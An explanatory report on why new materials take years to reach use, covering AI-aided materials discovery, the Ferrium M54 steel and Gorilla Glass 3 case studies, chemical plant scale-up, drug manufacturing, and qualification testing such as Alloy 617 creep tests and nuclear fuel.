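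The team used the model to narrow 4.4 million structures to about 500 highly ranked, non-toxic oxides, then picked 80 of them and tried to make 24. Eight samples bonded so strongly to their crucibles that nobody could analyse them, and seven of the other 16 matched the prediction. Counting the stuck samples as failures gives a success rate of 29%.

Most of the seven were not new, because the Materials Project wrongly listed some known compounds as purely theoretical. One structure that seemed new made up only 3.3% of its sample. In an earlier trial with a model that considered only composition, all nine attempts failed.

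The 24 experiments took three days in total, so making simple compounds like these need not be slow. Laboratories also have plenty of candidates. Making only 1% of the crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable would give them 3,800 new compounds. Knowing which ones are worth making is harder, because a stable compound may have no use.

Researchers can also search directly for materials with a useful property. The National Academies report *Designing Materials to Revolutionize and Engineer Our Future* (2023) describes a team that trained a model on about 750 polymers and used it to predict how well roughly 11,000 others would separate gases. The team made two of the most promising, and both separated carbon dioxide from methane better than the previous upper limit. Two polymers are a small sample, and a membrane that works in the laboratory still has to be developed into a product.

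### One steel's route to an aircraft

Ferrium M54, a high-strength steel, shows how little of the total time design can take. Its developer, QuesTek Innovations, is a small company that specialises in designing alloys by computer. In January 2007 it answered a US Navy request for a better landing-gear steel. The Navy later chose to use the steel in the hook shank of its T-45 training jet, the arm that holds the hook for stopping the aircraft on a carrier. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* follows the project until December 2015, when suppliers finished the first set of production parts:

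| Stage | Approximate length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 months | Computer modelling and choice of composition |
| Development | 28 months | Laboratory samples, then a 1,500-pound batch |
| Manufacturing | 54 months | Three 12-ton batches, specifications and trial parts |
| Deployment | 16 months | Forging, heat treatment and machining of production parts |

The project took nine years, or 108 months. If design had been instantaneous, it would have taken about 100 months, or 7% less time. These lengths are approximate because NIST gives 54 months for the manufacturing stage, though its dates, January 2010 to April 2014, span only 52, and because development began shortly before design ended.

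The end point matters more than these small errors. QuesTek's partner first sold the steel after about four years, and it took another three years to complete formal qualification:

| End point | Time from start | Greatest speed-up from faster design |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial sale | 4 years | 1.20 |
| Formal qualification | 7 years | 1.11 |
| First set of production parts | 9 years | 1.08 |

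Much of the delay came from funding, scheduling and purchasing rather than metallurgy. QuesTek depended on a government programme that funded small companies one phase at a time, so it had to wait for decisions between phases. It also had to fit its trial batches into other companies' production schedules. NIST concludes that medium-sized equipment reserved for development would have sped up the early scale-up work. After the manufacturing stage ended, another four months passed before the Navy ordered production parts, which is half as long as the design stage took.

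Other delays were technical. The steel in an early machining study was softer than in the finished parts, so machinists ran into new problems when they started on the real parts. These also had thin walls, which vibrated during cutting.

This doesn't mean that computers contributed only 7% of the benefit. Design took only eight months partly because QuesTek already had good models and its own databases. A company without them would probably have spent longer on design and had more to gain from AI.

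QuesTek also used models in the later stages. Engineers normally need data from ten production batches to set the official strength values for an aerospace metal. QuesTek predicted those values from three batches, which gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for trial parts before official approval.

Good design may have saved more time by avoiding repeats. QuesTek's earlier landing-gear steel, Ferrium S53, reportedly needed five rounds of design, whereas M54 needed one. If each extra round of designing, melting and testing had taken three months, four more would have added a year to the M54 project, longer than its entire design stage. Experience with S53 also helped because the company that forged the hook shanks had already learned to forge S53, which is similar in composition to M54.

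### A glass that took 22 months

Gorilla Glass 3, a scratch-resistant glass for phones, went from the start of design to use in about 22 months. NIST chose it as a second case study, and the two projects differ most in manufacturing:

| Stage | Ferrium M54 | Gorilla Glass 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Development | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| Manufacturing | 54 | 3 | 51 |
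| Deployment | 16 | 7 | 9 |

Corning, which makes the glass, owned the equipment for almost every step. It tested the new composition in a production-sized furnace during development, so it had solved many large-scale production problems before manufacturing began. It then only had to introduce the process at other plants with similar furnaces. The samples it sent to phone makers also came from full-size equipment, so the phone makers could test something close to the final product.

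Corning didn't need outside certification, which NIST notes can take a year or more for other materials. A cracked phone screen is less serious than a broken hook shank, which could destroy an aircraft. Corning also had experience from two earlier versions of the glass.

Corning's design process was also heavily computerised already. Its researchers used models to identify more than 50 candidate compositions, then melted small samples to compare them. If design had taken no time, the project would have taken 18 months instead of 22, a speed-up of 1.22. Saving four months on the steel project would have made almost no difference to its total length.

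These two projects are good evidence that the later stages can take anything from months to years. They are weaker evidence about the average material, since both succeeded. NIST also relied heavily on information from the companies that ran them.

### Do materials take 10 to 20 years to reach the market?

*Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (National Science and Technology Council, 2011) claims that new materials usually take 10 to 20 years to reach use. This White House paper launched the Materials Genome Initiative, the US programme to speed up materials development, and the claim was part of the case for the programme.

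The paper claims that new materials typically take 10 to 20 years to reach first use. Its one example, lithium-ion batteries, took about 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide adoption in the late 1990s, but wide adoption comes well after first use. Sony started selling the batteries in 1991, about 15 years after the concept. The paper also quotes a 2008 report in which the National Research Council hoped that better computer tools would cut the development cycle "from its current 10-20 years to 2 or 3 years".

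Official publications have given similar figures since. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Materials Manufacturing* (2016) gives 10 to 20 years "or more". The White House's *Materials Genome Initiative* web page gives 20 years and the same battery example. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years, compared with 2 to 5 for a consumer product.

The 20-year figure is older than any of these. In 1995 the metallurgist Tom Eagar listed nine materials that had each taken about 20 years to go from discovery to market. A list of slow cases can't show how long materials usually take, and fast ones are easy to find. Neodymium magnets, for example, were discovered in 1984 and in commercial production by 1986. Manufacturers already wanted a replacement for magnets made with cobalt.

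The best available average is still the 10.2 years that Scott and colleagues got from industry experts. But in the questionnaire, NIST's *Materials Genome Initiative Strategic Planning Study*, the experts were asked only for "generic estimates" for a typical project, and the widely repeated figure of 10 to 20 years may have influenced their answers.

Another problem is that NIST's two case studies begin when a company sets out to design a material for a known use, whereas the 20-year examples often begin with a scientific discovery made with no product in mind. Years can pass before someone thinks of a use for a material, and faster design would not shorten that wait.

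Ten years is therefore a reasonable guess for a demanding new material, and 20 years is plausible for one that begins as basic science. Neither figure is a measured average, which would require following a representative set of projects from the start, including the ones that failed.

### How much faster could it get?

According to Scott and colleagues, the experts also estimated that better shared data, more reliable models and easier access to pilot plants would cut companies' average time from 10.2 years to 6.6. This 1.5-fold speed-up is well short of the Initiative's goal of at least doubling the speed.

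They expected a much larger effect on cost. Companies would need to start only 5 projects for each material that reached use, instead of 9.8, and research spending per successful material would fall by 71%. These are forecasts, and the experts' opinions varied a lot.

*Accelerating Materials Innovation* (Friedersdorf and Warren, 2025) reviewed the Initiative after more than a decade. It found that computer-aided design had worked best for materials such as metals, where theory and software are well developed, and for new materials close in composition to existing ones. Even for metals, Friedersdorf and Warren consider missing experimental data the "critical bottleneck". They mention new alloys for a Navy aircraft and for US coins that took a fraction of the usual time, but give no new average, so it is unclear whether the Initiative has come close to its goal. They expect robotic laboratories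 to supply much of the missing data and AI models to replace slow simulations.

The widely discussed paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) is not evidence that AI speeds up materials research. The paper, by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with the help of an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

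## Why does moving from laboratory to factory take years?

A process that works in a laboratory may fail in a factory, because heat, mixing, impurities and wear all change with size. Engineers need time to find and fix these problems, as well as time to build the plant. Ferrium M54, a landing-gear steel, spent half of its nine years of development in the manufacturing stage.

### What changes with size

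Many chemical reactions give off heat, which has to escape through the walls of the vessel. The amount of heat depends on the vessel's volume, but how fast it escapes depends on the area of the walls. A vessel of the same shape that holds 10,000 times as much has only about 464 times the wall area, so each litre has about 1/22 as much wall area as before. If the walls of a one-litre flask have to be 3 °C cooler than the mixture, the walls of a 10,000-litre vessel have to be about 65 °C cooler.

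T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, made a petrol additive in a reactor that held about 9,300 litres. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners had first run about 110 batches in a one-litre reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The first batch in the full-size reactor, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly, and so did two of the next nine. T2 adjusted the recipe and the cooling, announced success after the 11th batch, and later made the batches a third larger in the same reactor. In December 2007, the cooling failed during the 175th batch and the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32.

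The laboratory batches had also shown no sign of a second, more violent reaction, which starts above about 199 °C, because they never got hotter than 193 °C. A company with more experience of such reactions would probably have tested for this and installed backup cooling.

Chemists can control a reaction's heat by adding one ingredient slowly, but this makes each batch take longer. Fauske & Associates, a process safety company, calculated that for one reaction in a 12,000-litre glass-lined vessel, the addition would need to take at least two hours.

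Mixing also gets harder. Engineers often try to keep the stirring power per litre the same. In a vessel with 10,000 times the volume, the stirrer then turns at about an eighth of the speed, so blending takes about eight times as long, according to the standard formulas for turbulent mixing. Keeping the blending time the same would require 464 times as much power per litre. If the ingredients react faster than they mix, parts of the vessel get too much of one ingredient and may produce unwanted by-products.

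Impurities can build up in factories because they usually recycle solvents and unreacted ingredients, which a laboratory might throw away. Suppose each pass through a plant creates one gram of an impurity, and 99% of the impurity in the plant returns with the recycled material. The amount rises towards 100 grams. A test without recycling would show one gram, and a test of ten passes would show about ten. Reaching 95 grams would take about 300 passes, or 25 days at two hours per pass. By then the impurity might be corroding pipes or spoiling a catalyst.

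### How pioneer plants have performed

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) measured how much trouble such problems cause. The study, for the US research organisation RAND, covered 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants that 34 companies had built in North America. Most of the plants used some technology new to commercial production.

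| Stage | Average length | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 months | 0–170 |
| Project definition (site, layout, main equipment) | 14 | 0–54 |
| Engineering design | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

These averages add up to seven and a half years, although construction usually began before the design was complete. If research had taken no time, the total would still have been about five and a half years, making the process about 1.4 times as fast.

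Companies also badly underestimated the cost. Unexpected inflation, new regulations, bad weather and other outside events explained only about a quarter of the total shortfall. After Merrow and colleagues removed those effects, the earliest estimates averaged 49% of what the plants eventually cost. Estimates made at the end of engineering design averaged 93%.

Most of the rest depended on how much the company knew. For every 10% of the budget spent on unproven steps, the estimate fell about 3 percentage points further short of the final cost. It fell another 2 percentage points short for each one-point increase on a 0–5 scale of impurity problems, and another 1 for each step in the plant. It also fell further short when information about the site and design was missing, and this effect was 50% larger if the process was still in research.

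Many plants then produced less than planned. Companies usually expected at least 85% of full capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with production data were still below that in the second half of their first year. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and the others 66%. Merrow and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

output (% of capacity) = 86 − 9.7 × new steps + 0.33 × balances known (%) − 4.1 × waste problems (0–5) − 18 if the plant handles solids

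The "balances" are equations for the energy and materials that enter and leave each step. Engineers use them to size the equipment, and they are more reliable when they come from an existing plant than from theory. For example, a plant with three new steps and a waste score of 2 would reach about 72% of capacity if it handles liquids and 70% of its balances come from existing plants. It would reach 39% if it handles solids and 25% of its balances come from existing plants.

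The formula accounts for 90% of the variation among these plants, but it would probably account for less among others, because the researchers chose its four variables from a long list after seeing the results and the companies volunteered their data.

Fixing a plant that performs poorly can take longer than building it. Hess (1985) found in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that innovative plants typically need four or five years to fix their basic performance problems. Such a plant may therefore not run well until nearly a decade after the research ends.

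### Why solids are harder

The 15 plants in the RAND study that handled mainly solids averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 84% for those that handled liquids and gases. *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986) traced the main problems to physical and mechanical difficulties, such as abrasion and moving materials, rather than to chemistry.

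An engineer can predict how a liquid will flow through a large pipe from a few measurements on a small one. Powders and grains are much less predictable. Bell (2005), in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, explains that their behaviour can depend on everything that has happened to them since they formed. For example, crystals break as they pass through pumps and dryers, and the fragments may clog the next machine. Laboratory workers often filter and move small samples by hand, so they may never see the problem.

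Bell, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, also reports later figures from Merrow on 508 plants. Those that processed raw solids, such as ore, reached 77% of capacity, up from less than 40% in an earlier comparison. Part of the improvement may have come from using less new technology.

Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), which sells advice on building such plants and so has an interest in emphasising their risks. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on almost 1,300 innovative projects in IPA's private database. Each new step cuts output in the second half of the first year by 2.6% in plants that process liquids and gases, but by nearly 8% in plants that process uniform solids. With three new steps, the uniform-solids plants average 65% of planned output. Plants that process mixed solids, such as ore or household waste, average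 less than half.

Connecting familiar steps in a new way also causes trouble. In IPA's data, each new connection adds half a month to start-up and reduces capacity by 4.7%. Merrow and colleagues found no separate effect in 1981, but their sample was much smaller. New technology adds time mostly before construction, when engineers collect the data they need, and afterwards, when they try to get the plant working. It does not seem to slow design and construction, partly because companies prioritize projects that use it.

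### What a pilot plant can find

A company can look for these problems in an integrated pilot plant, a small version of the whole process that includes any recycling. It can also build a cheaper process development unit, which contains only the steps that are new. Merrow compares the two in chemical projects:

| | Integrated pilot plant | Process development unit |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $15 million | $8 million |
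| Average time from planning to start-up | 29 months | 28 months |
| Provided the essential data | 70% of the time | 40% of the time |

The cheaper unit saves almost no time. Suppose that a company builds an integrated pilot if its first attempt fails, and that this second attempt works. Starting with the cheaper unit would then take about 45 months on average, compared with 38 for an integrated pilot, though it would be slightly cheaper, at about $17 million instead of $19.5 million. This assumes that the two kinds of unit had equally difficult jobs, which may not be true.

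Some projects can skip the integrated pilot. Merrow mentions a process that went straight from the laboratory to a plant 350,000 times larger, but it had only two new steps and used only liquids and gases. According to IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry*, the case for a pilot of this kind is strongest when a process has many linked steps, several new steps, a recycled stream or a solid feedstock.

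The pilot also has to use realistic ingredients. One company in Merrow's paper developed a plastic recycling process using clean, simulated waste, and started on its commercial plant without a pilot. It then discovered that real waste contained things like cigarette butts and chewing gum. The process could not handle one of the contaminants, so the company had to stop and build a pilot.

### Simulations and smaller pilots

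Computer simulation can reduce this work. Once engineers have measured the heat of a reaction, they can calculate how much cooling the reactor needs, and they can simulate how simple liquids mix. Merrow considers simulators most useful for uniform materials with known properties and less useful for solids. Better software would help engineers compare designs, but it can't predict the effect of a contaminant that nobody has included in the simulation.

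A digital twin is a simulation continually updated with measurements from real equipment. Chemical Processing's *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller* describes how engineers can use one to choose which tests to run and to shorten a pilot's trials, but it gives no figures for the time saved. A twin needs equipment to measure, so it is an ordinary simulation until the pilot is built.

Companies can also build many small units instead of one large one. A hundred 100-litre vessels have 4.6 times as much wall area as one 10,000-litre vessel of the same shape, and engineers can test one before they buy the rest. Small units avoid much of the problem with heat and mixing, but they require the company to buy and maintain more equipment. Impurities can still build up if the units share recycled material.

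Pilot plants can also be smaller if they test only the riskiest part of the process. In polymer production, most pilot plants have 0.1–1% of the full plant's capacity. For processes that handle solids, Merrow warns that a useful pilot plant may need 10% of full capacity or more, because a small crusher can produce a different mix of particle sizes from a large one.

| Problem | How engineers can usually find it |
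|---|---|
| Overheating | Laboratory heat measurements and calculation |
| Poor mixing of simple liquids | Simulation and a small test unit |
| Blockages and broken particles | A fairly large pilot with real feedstock |
| Impurities that build up | A long run of an integrated pilot with recycling |
| Slow corrosion and wear | A long run with the same materials as the factory |

### Tesla's dry-coated batteries

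Tesla's attempt to change how it makes batteries shows how long a production problem can last. Manufacturers normally mix electrode powder with a liquid, spread it on metal foil and dry it in huge ovens. In 2019, Tesla bought a company with a dry method. In September 2020, Tesla said that dry coating would cut the factory space and energy needed for electrodes to a tenth, and the cost of a battery by about 10%, The Information reported.

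The hard material in the cathode, one of the battery's two electrodes, then dented the rollers that pressed it. According to Teslarati, this happened on the pilot production line but not in earlier laboratory work. A Tesla executive called it an engineering problem rather than a scientific one. EE Power reports that Tesla also had trouble keeping the coating even and the process produced too much heat at larger scale.

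CleanTechnica's *Tesla 4680 Battery Update* (2022) quotes a source who told Reuters that Tesla could make the batteries in small volumes but got too many rejects in large ones. Reuters' *Tesla plans four new batteries in 2026, including for robotaxi* (October 2024) relayed a report that Tesla was losing 70–80% of its cathodes in test production, while conventional battery makers lost under 2% of their components. At those rates, Tesla would need to make 333 to 500 cathodes to get 100 good ones, compared with about 102 for a conventional maker. Tesla did not comment on the figures.

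In January 2026, more than five years after the announcement, Tesla told investors that it was making both electrodes with the dry process, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla says its 4680 cells now use full dry-electrode process*. In May, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was still describing the large cost savings as yet to come, according to The Driven's *Elon Musk confirms Tesla dry cathode tech could “significantly reduce” battery costs* (2026).

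### Moving a drug into the factory

Drug companies do much of their scale-up while clinical trials are under way. Chemists may make the first few grams of a drug by whatever method works. In process development, they look for a method that a factory can run safely and repeatedly. For biologics (drugs made by living cells), engineers also have to move the cells from flasks into tanks that may hold thousands of litres. Oxygen and nutrients may not reach all the cells equally in these tanks, which can change the protein the cells make.

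A company that changes its process has to show that the new product is similar enough to the one patients took in the trials, which is called comparability. Laboratory tests often suffice, but a worrying difference can lead to another trial in people. The company also makes validation batches, commonly three in a row at full scale, to show that the process gives consistent results. Site transfer, which means moving production to another factory, requires the company to repeat much of this work.

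A transfer often takes one to two years, and building a new factory can take several more. Companies may save time by copying an existing plant. Bell notes that drug makers often do this because reaching the market quickly and satisfying regulators matter more to them than running the most productive plant.

Manufacturing delays a drug only if it takes longer than the trials. Suppose transfer and validation take two years and begin at the same time as Phase III, which takes two and a half years in Paul's model. Manufacturing is then ready six months before the trial ends. If the drug works so well that the trial ends after one year, the company has to wait another year for the factory.

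The company could start preparing the factory earlier, as some vaccine makers did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it would risk wasting the money. In Paul's model, 30% of drugs entering Phase III fail there. If the company started at the beginning of Phase II, it would waste the work about three-quarters of the time.

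## Why are new materials and parts tested for years before use?

Even when a factory can make a new alloy reliably, qualifying it for use in an aircraft or a reactor may still take years.

Qualification has to show that every batch is at least as strong as the designers assumed, that the material will stay strong enough for the whole life of the part, and that the factory will keep making it in the same way. Consistent manufacturing matters because test results apply only to material made like the samples. Under US aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company must follow an approved specification for any process that needs close control, such as gluing or heat treatment, and must support each new fabrication method with a test programme. A change that looks minor, such as a different heat treatment, can therefore require new tests.

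### Design values

Two pieces of the same alloy rarely break at exactly the same load, so engineers design with a figure that nearly all pieces exceed. Aerospace engineers use two main versions:

- **A-basis:** At least 99% of pieces are this strong, with 95% confidence. (For metals, the A-basis value also can't exceed the minimum in the purchasing specification.)
- **B-basis:** At least 90% of pieces are this strong, with 95% confidence.

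The rule for large aircraft, eCFR's *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, requires the 99% level where the failure of one part would make a component lose its structural integrity, but accepts the 90% level where other parts could safely take over the load. A company may use a higher design value if it tests a specimen of each item before use.

The simplest way to find a B-basis value is to test several pieces and take the lowest result. This works if at least one of them comes from the weakest 10% of all pieces. Each piece has a 90% chance of missing that group, so the chance that all n pieces miss it is 0.9ⁿ, which must be 5% or less. It is 5.2% with 28 pieces and 4.7% with 29, so the company needs 29. For an A-basis value, the chance is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 pieces.

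This method assumes nothing about how strength varies, but companies can test fewer pieces if the results fit a standard statistical curve. The main US handbook for aerospace metals requires at least 100 tests to establish the shape of the curve, or 299 if no standard curve fits (Rubadue, 2015, *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties*).

Extra tests also let designers use more of the material's real strength. MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, part of a US military handbook on composites, gives an example with an average strength of 1,000 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 125. In truth, 90% of pieces are stronger than 840 MPa. The table shows the B-basis value a company would get if its sample happened to have exactly the true average and spread:

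| Pieces tested | B-basis value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 574 MPa |
| 10 | 706 MPa |
| 30 | 778 MPa |
| 100 | 809 MPa |
| Unlimited | 840 MPa |

A company that stopped at ten tests would have to design as if the material were 16% weaker than it is, which would make its parts heavier.

### Why one batch isn't enough

Pieces from the same batch tend to resemble one another, so testing many of them reveals little about the next batch. The military handbook has a formula for this. If a company tests J pieces from each batch, and ρ is the correlation between two pieces from the same batch, then:

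equivalent independent tests = total tests / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

The handbook suggests using a ρ of one half for planning when the true value is unknown. At that value, 100 pieces from a single batch count as only two independent tests, while ten pieces from each of ten batches count as 18.

The metals handbook therefore calls for its 100 tests to cover ten heats, or separate melts of the metal. For composites, NCAMP, a US centre that qualifies aircraft materials, uses three or five batches. Testing a few more pieces costs little compared with making another batch, so the number of batches often affects cost and time more than the number of tests does.

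3D-printed metals need even more evidence because their strength depends heavily on the process. Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024) describes a separate volume of the metals handbook for them. That volume requires larger samples, and the manufacturer must show that it is making good material and parts.

### Alloy 617

The rules for using Alloy 617, a metal made mostly of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, in nuclear reactors took 27 years to go from first draft to approval. Ordinary reactors run at about 290 °C, but some proposed designs would run much hotter. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the code that lists which metals designers may use. Before Alloy 617 was approved, the code listed only five for high-temperature reactors, and none could be used above about 750 °C.

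Faster discovery would not have saved any of those years, because the alloy already existed. *The Effect of Cold Work on Properties of Alloy 617* (Wright, 2014) reports that ASME had already approved it for non-nuclear boilers and pressure vessels, and that researchers had tested it extensively for reactors in the 1980s. In 1992, its supporters submitted a draft code case, a proposal to allow its use under the nuclear rules, but they stopped before the approval process was complete.

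When interest in high-temperature reactors revived, a second effort to qualify the alloy took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million. ASME gave final approval in 2019 for use at up to 950 °C. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020) calls the alloy the first new material in the code for 30 years, although it also dates the previous high-temperature addition to the 1990s.

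The researchers could reuse the data from the 1980s, but manufacturers had since added a second melting step. The researchers therefore tested modern batches to check that the old results still applied.

Voting took the last three of the 12 years. A working group, a subgroup and a full committee each had to agree, and their volunteer members met only four times a year. Cutting the voting to one year would have shortened the project by a sixth without removing any tests.

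### Testing for creep

The slowest tests were for creep, the gradual stretching of a hot metal under a steady load. Creep becomes important above about half the metal's melting temperature. Researchers hang a load on a sample in a furnace and record how it stretches, sometimes for years, until it breaks.

The ASME code allows Alloy 617 to be used at high temperatures for 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. Idaho National Laboratory reports that ASME lets researchers extrapolate to three times the length of their tests, so they needed about 33,000 hours of data, or 3.75 years. *Review of Code Cases Permitting Use of Nickel-Based Alloy 617* (Brust, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2022), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites guidance that allows a factor of up to five for well-behaved alloys, which would require only 2.3 years of data. The actual data included 348 tests to breaking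 point on 29 heats (batches) of the alloy, and the longest test ran for about 40,000 hours.

To combine tests at different temperatures, the researchers used the Larson-Miller parameter:

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time in hours until the metal breaks, and C is a constant for the material. At a given load, P should be the same at every temperature, so a short test at a high temperature can replace a long one at a lower temperature.

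A sample that breaks after 54 days at 1,050 °C should last 100,000 hours at 950 °C under the same load if C is 20, but only 39,000 hours if C is 15. Brust and colleagues describe values from 15 to 20 as typical, which helps explain why ASME wants some tests to run for years instead of relying only on shorter tests at higher temperatures.

The allowable stress also depends on how the data are fitted. When the NRC's staff used a curve instead of a straight line, the allowable stress for 100,000 hours at 950 °C was 11% lower. They considered the difference acceptable because the design rules have other safety margins.

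A power plant may be designed to run for 60 years. Qualifying a part for that long would take 20 years of tests under the threefold rule, so designers may plan to replace the hottest parts instead. Designers also need separate evidence on corrosion and radiation, which the code case doesn't cover. In one study that Brust and colleagues cite, Alloy 617 broke sooner in helium, which some of these reactors use as a coolant, than in air.

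### Nuclear fuel

New nuclear fuel usually takes 20 to 25 years to go from concept to qualification, because developers need extensive radiation tests under many conditions (*Mechanistic Multiscale Uncertainty Propagation in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification*).

For each test, workers make fuel samples and leave them in a research reactor until enough of the fuel's atoms have split. They then wait for the most intense radioactivity to die down, ship the samples to a shielded laboratory and cut them open. If the fuel has swollen or cracked, the developer may have to change it and start again. Later, a power company usually tries some full-size fuel in a commercial reactor, where fuel typically stays for four to six years.

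Smaller samples can shorten the time in the reactor. The temperature difference between a fuel pellet's centre and surface is proportional to the heat produced per unit of volume times the square of the radius. A pellet half as wide can therefore run at four times the power density with the same temperature difference, and undergo five years' worth of fission in 15 months. But some damage, such as corrosion of the fuel's metal casing, depends on time as well as on the amount of fission, and in the small sample it would have had only 15 months to build up.

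### Wind turbine blades

The same trade-off between speed and realism applies to energy equipment outside the nuclear industry. A wind turbine that turns ten times a minute makes about 130 million turns in 25 years, and gravity bends each blade back and forth once per turn. Manufacturers test a new design by shaking a full-size blade at its natural frequency. If a long blade swings once every two seconds, 130 million swings would take more than eight years.

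Test engineers instead bend the blade harder and fewer times. They commonly assume that damage to glass fibre rises with the tenth power of the load. On that assumption, 2 million swings at a 52% higher load represent all 130 million, and they take 46 days of continuous shaking. Tests in two directions, preparation and inspections can extend the whole programme to several months or more. If damage rose with the eighth power of the load, the same test would represent only 11 years of use.

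### Ways to shorten qualification

Companies can try to predict design values with physics. QuesTek did this for its landing-gear steel, Ferrium M54, but the prediction didn't replace official approval. A metal's average strength is also easier to predict than the strength of the weakest 1% of pieces, which may depend on stray flaws.

Accelerated fuel qualification applies a similar idea to nuclear fuel. *Accelerating nuclear fuel development and qualification* describes how developers first use simulations to find out which properties matter most, then measure those properties in small, separate experiments. They still test complete fuel, but hope to need fewer of those tests. The *Accelerated Fuel Qualification White Paper* sets a goal of qualifying fuel in as little as five years.

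Recent results are still far from showing that five years is possible. Choi, Rizk and colleagues applied the method to a General Atomics fuel by simulating accelerated tests (*Accelerated Fuel Qualification of Fast Modular Reactor Fuel in a Thermal Reactor*, 2026). The fuel company Lightbridge has begun physical tests, and its first samples came out of Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *First Lightbridge fuel samples removed from INL's Advanced Test Reactor*, 2026). The samples were of fuel material, so tests of complete fuel are still to come. The International Atomic Energy Agency also has a four-year project to write guidance on more efficient tests (World Nuclear News, *IAEA project focuses on research reactor testing of fuels and materials*, 2026).

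Reusing old data can save the most time, because someone has already run the long tests. An aircraft maker can choose a composite from NCAMP's shared database and show that its own version is equivalent by testing one or two batches instead of three or five. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies applying to build commercial reactors use test data from demonstrations by the Departments of Energy and War, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). The time saved depends on how closely the new reactor resembles the one in the demonstration.

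Another option is to approve a material for a limited time and keep testing it. Many nuclear plants already keep samples of their vessel's steel inside the reactor. The samples age faster than the vessel wall because they sit closer to the fuel, so operators can remove and break them to estimate how the wall will age.

A similar approach could work for creep. A plant could open with an 11.4-year limit after 3.75 years of tests, while some samples stay under load. Ten years later, the longest tests would have run for 13.75 years, enough under the threefold rule to support 41 years of use. The plant would have opened decades before anyone could have tested its parts for their full life. This approach is safest for parts that inspectors can reach and that show damage before they break. Idaho National Laboratory is still collecting data on how cracks grow in hot reactor alloys, partly to help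 plan such inspections, according to the lab's *Alloy qualification*.

### Are all the tests necessary?

Some failures appear only after a long time. Nickel alloys can develop relaxation cracking, in which stresses left over from welding or bending slowly pull the metal's grains apart. Brust and colleagues note that parts typically fail this way after one or two years of service, so a six-month test could easily miss it. The main remedy for Alloy 617 is a three-hour heat treatment at 980 °C before use. But the NRC's staff thought this alone might not be enough, and recommended that reactor companies make their own plans to prevent the cracking.

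Other requirements may be stricter than they need to be. ASME bases its load limits for hot metal partly on when creep starts to speed up, a stage called tertiary creep. It adopted this rule after pressurised tubes leaked sooner than ordinary creep tests had predicted. In stainless steel, tertiary creep comes with tiny cavities that can lead to leaks, but Alloy 617 often reaches this stage without measurable cavities. Idaho National Laboratory's *Progress Report on Alloy 617 Time Dependent Allowables* records that an ASME working group advised that the rule was not appropriate for the alloy. The final code case kept the rule, and the NRC's reviewers welcomed the extra margin. Dropping it would have allowed thinner parts but would not have shortened the longest tests.

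Aircraft makers have a stronger case for cutting tests on composites, which they may test as single layers, then as stacks of layers, then as larger pieces of structure. FAA's *Laminate Statistical Allowable Generation for Fiber-Reinforced Composite Materials* calls the requirements "a costly burden" and describes a way to use the variability of single layers to set design values for whole stacks. If results from single layers predict the behavior of stacks well, many of the later tests add little information.

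Strength tests are also a poor way to find very rare defects. If one piece in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a company that tests 299 pieces has a 74% chance of finding no flawed ones. Controlling the process and inspecting finished parts protect better against these defects, so skipping some strength tests may be less dangerous than letting a factory change its process without checking the results.

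## Does research done entirely on computers escape the bottleneck?

In mathematics, software and parts of AI research, people can propose, test and correct ideas entirely on computers, without waiting for metal to creep or patients to recover, so AI can speed up the whole loop. Some of this work has become much faster. It still slows down when people have to review the results or when the next step is physical, and AI research also needs scarce computing power.

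### Why the loop can close

In OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, every mixture had to incubate for 20 hours before anyone knew whether it worked. A mathematical proof needs no incubation, and mathematicians can write it in Lean, a language in which software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the faulty proof and the system has to try again.

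Fast checking makes a high failure rate tolerable. Suppose that only one attempted proof in 1,000 works, but an AI system can write and check 100 attempts every ten minutes. On average, it will find a working proof in less than two hours, whereas no company could afford clinical trials that failed that often.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

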